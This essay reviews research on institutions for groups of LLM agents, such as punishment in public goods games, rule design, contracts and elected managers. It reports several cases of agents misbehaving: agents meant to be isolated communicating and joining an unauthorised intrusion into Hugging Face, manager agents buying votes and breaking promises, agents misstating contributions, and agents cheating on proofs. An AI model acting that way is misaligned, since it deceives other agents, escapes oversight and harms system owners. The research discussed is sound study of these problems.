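Sanctions that cost a lot early in the game can be worthwhile in the long run, as they were for people, but 15 rounds may be too few to recover the cost. Attributing every contributed token to sanctions, as in the last column, is a generous allowance for this, because agents would have contributed some of those tokens anyway.

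### Whether the institution did the work

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that models with higher SI participation generally earned more. Across the nine settings, the correlation between SI share and earnings is 0.50 (calculated from the published averages). With so few settings, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in six. The correlation rises to 0.67 without the two settings that were run only once, so the association may well be real. But sanctions need not be the cause, because a model inclined to cooperate might both choose the SI and contribute heavily in either institution.

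The clearest evidence of this comes from GPT-4o-mini. Its agents chose the sanction-free institution (SFI) about four times in ten but never free rode. They contributed at least 15 tokens 83 percent of the time. Even if every agent in the sanctioning institution (SI) contributed that much, about 60 percent of those in the SFI must have as well.

GPT-4o-mini agents may have lost many tokens to punishment they did not need. If they contributed equally in both institutions, members of the SFI would have earned 48.9 tokens a round and members of the SI about 36, because only SI members bore the cost of punishment. Closing the SI would then have gained the population 7.5 tokens per agent per round. The published averages do not give contributions separately for each institution, so the true difference could be smaller. But punishment this expensive is worthwhile only if it raises contributions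 a lot, and each agent had at most 20 tokens to contribute.

The o3-mini-medium agents, by contrast, all joined the SI but earned only slightly more than they would have if everyone had free-ridden. None of them ever entered the SFI, so their contributions with and without sanctions can't be compared. They might have settled on the same 10 tokens in the SFI.

Llama's contributions barely changed when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made punishment weaker or more expensive. Agents gave 18.7 tokens in the standard game, 18.8 when a punishment token removed only one token from its target, and 18.5 when it removed three but also cost three. Each variation ran only once. If fear of punishment had kept contributions high, they should have fallen when punishment removed so much less per token spent. It is more likely that Llama agents would have contributed almost as much under any rules.

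The sanctioning institution (SI) may still have been useful. Its existence alone could have reassured agents that others would contribute, and some models may have needed that reassurance. The study can't settle the question because every agent was free to choose between institutions, even when the payoffs and wording were varied.

Randomly assigning groups of agents to institutions would settle whether sanctions make them better off. Researchers would place some groups of seven identical agents in the SI for the whole game and others in the SFI, with the same prompts and payoffs, and let a third set choose. The difference in earnings between the first two sets would be the effect of the institution itself. Comparing either with the third would show the effect of being able to choose, as *Voting with Feet* did for people. For GPT-4o-mini, about a dozen groups of each kind should usually be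 enough to detect a difference of 5 tokens, based on the variation between the published runs. At the prices Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid, all 36 runs would cost less than $7.

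## Whether the choice should be left to the agents

An experimenter or a company that deploys agents can assign them to the sanctioning institution (SI) or the sanction-free institution (SFI). Some researchers think the people responsible for AI agents should decide which rules apply to them. On this view, people should design the institutions, test them on the agents that will use them, and treat the agents' preferences as one piece of evidence among others.

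### The case for designed institutions

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that making each model safe is not enough, because the same agents can behave very differently as a group under different rules. He begins with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during security evaluations. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work, and developed unplanned shared conventions. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes more generally that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members.

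Törnberg also warns against copying human institutions unchanged. Sanctions and reputations work on people partly because a person stays the same person. An agent's operator, the person or organization running it, can escape a penalty by copying the agent, replacing it, or giving it a new identity. He therefore proposes holding operators accountable and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. People would decide the group's purposes and the risks it may take, while agents would decide how to do the work. Any agent with authority over others would have to record the reasons for its decisions, and an independent appeal could overturn them.

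The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concentrates on sanctions. Two of its authors, David Guzman Piedrahita and Zhijing Jin, also worked on the main study of the two institutions. The paper proposes evaluating a model together with its institution rather than alone. The main study's results support this, since the same sanctioning stage barely reduced the payoffs of GPT-4o agents but left o3-mini-high agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

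The position paper also distinguishes a sanction from the institution that authorises it. The institution should make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The o1-mini agent that lost more than 40 tokens in its first round for an ordinary contribution had none of these protections. It received no explanation for the punishment and could not appeal or get the tokens back.

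The paper calls for tests that vary the model, the task, the shared resource, the mix of agents, who enforces the rules, and how an offender can make amends. It explicitly does not call for more punishment, which fits the experiments in which a punishment stage failed to raise models' contributions. This research plan offers no evidence yet that designed institutions do better than chosen ones. On their poster for the paper, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues add the moral argument that people should have a say in the values built into AI agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences of what the agents do, even if AI systems could design and run those institutions themselves.

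*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the rules should make compliance each agent's best choice whatever the others do. It relies on mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it.

In the game with two institutions, a program could achieve this by charging agents for every token they withhold. Withholding a token gains an agent 0.77 tokens in a group of seven and 0.87 in a group of twelve, so a charge of 0.9 tokens would make full contribution the most profitable choice in either group (calculated from the payoff rules). If every agent contributed fully, none would pay the charge. Agents also wouldn't have to pay for enforcement, so there would be no second-order free riders.

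*Institutional AI* claims that such rules work regardless of an agent's internal preferences, but a charge in tokens can only influence an agent that cares about tokens. Llama agents gave nearly everything even though each contributed token cost them 0.77, so models don't always follow this incentive. The designer also has to know which behaviour to reward. A second paper titled *Institutional AI* (2026) applies the approach to agents that might collude in a market, where the rules should prevent the agents from cooperating.

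### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents could also write their own rules. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents voted on with rules that a program found by search. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in groups of six. They played in three environments:

- In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, the multiplier was 1.5, and agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent.
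- In the gridworld, agents moved around a small map, collected materials for their team's building project, and could attack or steal.
- In the trading game, agents exchanged goods to meet private goals.

In each environment, an overseer removed the worst-performing agent every ten turns. Agents in the deliberation runs started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted without debate and adopted those that won a majority. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules, tried each version in simulation, and kept the ones that scored well. The agents then played under the winning version and could not change it.

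Niranjani and colleagues scored each run as 0.5 times productivity plus 0.3 times survival minus 0.2 times conflict. The highest possible score was about 0.6, because the overseer always removed most of the agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Rules agents voted on | Rules found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
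| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The search produced significantly better results than voting in the first two environments. Neither method helped with trading, where a good offer depends on what each partner privately wants.

In the public goods game, the best rules from the search required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this every round, and spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less, with a limit of one token a round. If five agents follow this rule, a lone free rider loses 15 tokens, twice the 7.5 it gains by withholding everything (calculated from the payoff rules). Agents did not adopt a rule of this kind in any of the 30 deliberation runs. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members.

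That conclusion depends on what counts as punishment. Niranjani and colleagues count only costly peer punishment, which they define as a rule telling an agent to accept a personal cost to reduce another agent's payoff. This definition excludes penalties from a central authority, which 29 of the 30 groups adopted. One group voted to cut an agent's share of resources by 5 percent if it contributed too little. The agents do not seem to have objected to enforcement in general. Like most of the people in Fehr and Williams's experiment, they preferred to have someone else carry it out.

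The simulation had no way to apply the penalties that agents voted for, so an agent that broke a rule lost nothing. The experiment therefore compared a usable punishment with penalties that had no effect. The comparison would be fairer if the program collected whatever fines the agents adopted.

The search instructions also explained that free riding was best for the individual and full contribution best for the group, and the prompt for rating candidate rules asked whether they used punishment strategically. The deliberation prompts contained no such hints. The public goods groups had only four chances to amend their rules, while the search ran for 30 iterations.

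It isn't clear how much the punishment rule contributed to the better scores. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero in every public goods run, and their appendix defines that score as the share of tokens spent on punishment. If nobody punished, the threat of punishment or the plain instruction to contribute 10 tokens must have been enough to improve the scores.

But their wealth figures don't fit a game without punishment. In some runs they set the multiplier to 1, so contributions neither created nor destroyed tokens, and average wealth should have been the same under every set of rules. Yet groups without rules ended about 13 percent poorer than groups under the search's rules (calculated from the published productivity scores). Punishment is the only action in the game that could have destroyed those tokens. Either some agents did punish and the conflict score doesn't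 reflect it, or the program lost tokens some other way.

The search's rules did worst when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75. Each contributed token then lost a quarter of its value, so the group did best if nobody contributed. The rules still called for full contributions, which left agents with 7.5 tokens a round instead of 10. Groups under these rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for groups without rules and 0.54 for groups that voted on their own rules. The voting groups could see the current multiplier and adapt. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting the agents amend them.

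### Agreements that agents can refuse

Tewolde and colleagues tested a compromise between rules set by a designer and rules written by the agents. In two of their mechanisms, the designer fixes the type of agreement, the agents propose and vote on the terms, and each agent can still refuse to take part.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, they used the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach the minimum. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

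The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs make up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | How it works | Mixed population | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing and see one another's recent moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
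| Reputation | Partners change every round, and agents see a new partner's recent moves | 0.32 | – |
| Extended reputation | Agents also see how their partner's earlier partners had played | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | A program plays for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan they all know | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Agents who accept the contract pay one another according to what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

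Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation among purely self-interested players. Yet the payoffs range from 0.23 to 0.80, so a proof that cooperation is possible is weak evidence that a given population will achieve it. Universal defection also remains stable under all of these mechanisms.

The public goods game shows why contracts work well. Each player starts with one point and gains half a point by keeping it rather than contributing it. Suppose a contract makes each defector give 0.3 points to each of the other two players. A defector then gains 0.5 points but loses 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do. In this game, 94 percent of the contracts that agents proposed made cooperation at least as profitable as defection in every case. Points transferred under a contract also go to the other players,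 whereas each punishment token in the SI destroys four tokens.

The agents did not benefit equally, however. In the mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to partners that defect. A contract also needs an authority that makes the payments binding, so these agents chose terms within an institution that someone else had built. The benchmark did not include costly punishment, so it cannot show whether contracts would do better than the SI.

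### What agents did with the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tests what happens when one agent holds all the power to sanction. Groups of five play a public goods game with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. A manager sees what each member contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token changes the target's payoff by three. In the version with elections, the group votes for a manager every five rounds.

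Most of the apparent effect of enforcement by managers probably came from letting agents talk. The paper counts an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributes anything at all. With neither a manager nor messages, Grok 3 agents cooperated 16 percent of the time and Qwen Plus agents 0 percent. With both, the rates were 100 percent for Grok and between 56 and 76 percent for Qwen. With messages but no manager, they were 95 percent for Grok and 62 percent for Qwen.

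Groups that mixed five different models provide a better comparison because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. In the five mixes that included Qwen, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without an elected manager. In the one mix without Qwen, it was only half a point lower. A manager therefore seems to have helped mainly when the group contained a persistent free rider, although each mix had only two runs without a manager.

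Managers sometimes achieved high cooperation without sanctioning anyone. In six pairings, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. Cooperation was at least 91 percent in all six, although the published results show no punishments or rewards. The workers may have responded to the threat of punishment, to the messages, or to both.

Paying the manager led more models to make private deals to win the position, such as offering rewards for votes. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen made these deals. When the position paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made them too, and only GPT-4o never did. Agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that could be traced from promise to outcome.

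The experiment also varied who could see punishments. They were public in one condition, visible only to the target in another, and anonymous in a third, where the target saw the loss but not who had caused it or why. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents never misstated their planned contributions when punishment was public, but misstated them in 2 to 4 percent of messages when it was anonymous. Qwen agents did so about 21 percent of the time in both conditions. The differences for the first three models are small and come from a few runs without margins of error, so they are weak evidence that public punishment keeps agents honest.

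Elections almost never removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Opponents tended to split their votes among several challengers, so the manager won with less than a majority. A group with a bad manager was therefore likely to keep it, and its members had no other group to join.

### The case for leaving the choice open

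The freedom to leave protects agents when voting does not. An agent in the SFI can always earn at least 40 tokens a round by contributing nothing, so an agent that cares about its earnings won't stay long in an SI that pays less. This limits how much enforcers can take, because even in a fully cooperative SI, members earn less than 40 tokens on average if enforcers use more than three punishment tokens per member per round.

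This protection works only if agents use it, and the agents that most needed to leave an expensive institution did not always do so. In their single run, o3-mini-high agents averaged 37 tokens a round, although any of them could have secured 40 in the SFI.

Agents may also know things that the designer does not. Rules that worked well at a multiplier of 1.5 made groups poorer at 0.75, and the agents who could see the multiplier voted for better ones. When many agents leave an institution, the designer has a reason to check how much enforcement reduces their earnings. Without that movement, the designer would have to notice the problem from earnings alone, with no other group for comparison.

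The strongest practical argument for leaving the choice to the agents is that they often belong to different owners. A company can assign its own agents to an institution, but it has no authority over a competitor's agents that trade in the same market or use the same software. An institution can therefore cover both companies' agents only if both companies consent. Tewolde and colleagues chose their mechanisms partly for this reason. Training or prompting a model to be generous works only if its developer or user wants this, while a contract can also appeal to agents whose owners want them to be selfish.

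This kind of consent doesn't require each agent to choose again every round. An owner could decide in advance which institutions its agents may join and accept responsibility for what they do there. This would fit Törnberg's proposal to hold operators accountable, and it would stop an agent from leaving an institution after one bad round, as the o1-mini agent did.

### How free exit shelters free riders

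An agent that can leave a badly run institution can also leave a well-run one to avoid contributing. How much this harms the institution depends on whether the agent loses the benefits when it leaves. In the game with two institutions, the agent loses them because each institution has its own pot.

Agents can keep using many shared resources after they leave the group that maintains them. The poster for the ICML paper gives open-source code, public databases and computing power as examples of resources that agents share. An agent that stops helping to maintain a public codebase, for instance, can still use the code. If agents that left the SI still received an equal share of its pot, they could free ride on its members without risking punishment. Free exit would then defeat the purpose of the SI, and contributors would have to either keep outsiders from using the resource or bring them under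 the same rules.

Frequent movement between groups also weakens cooperation that depends on how partners will treat each other later. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, average payoffs were 0.59 when agents kept the same partners and 0.32 when partners changed every round, even though agents could see a new partner's recent moves. Under the reputation mechanisms, agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A good record therefore did little to protect an agent, and an operator could erase a bad record by restarting the agent under a new name.

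Unlike punishment in the SI, a ban or a damaged reputation takes effect only later, when the agent may already have left. To address this, the institution could take a deposit from every agent that joins and return it only if the agent has met its obligations. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding everything for one round, so a deposit of 16 would make it unprofitable to join, free ride once and leave. An operator that created a new identity would have to pay another deposit. The institution would have to check for violations before agents could leave, and require a larger deposit if it checked less than once a round.

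Törnberg suggests linking benefits to contributions more directly. In his example of a scientific journal for AI agents, operators earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. An operator that contributes no reviews soon cannot publish, so reviewers don't have to use their own resources to punish it. But agents could earn credits with careless reviews or by colluding, so the journal would also have to check the reviews.

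Agents may help enforce rules even if nobody assigns them to. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and some began to cheat. About 24 percent of the agents investigated the cheating, warned others or filed complaints without being assigned to, but they had no power to penalise the cheats or undo the cheating.
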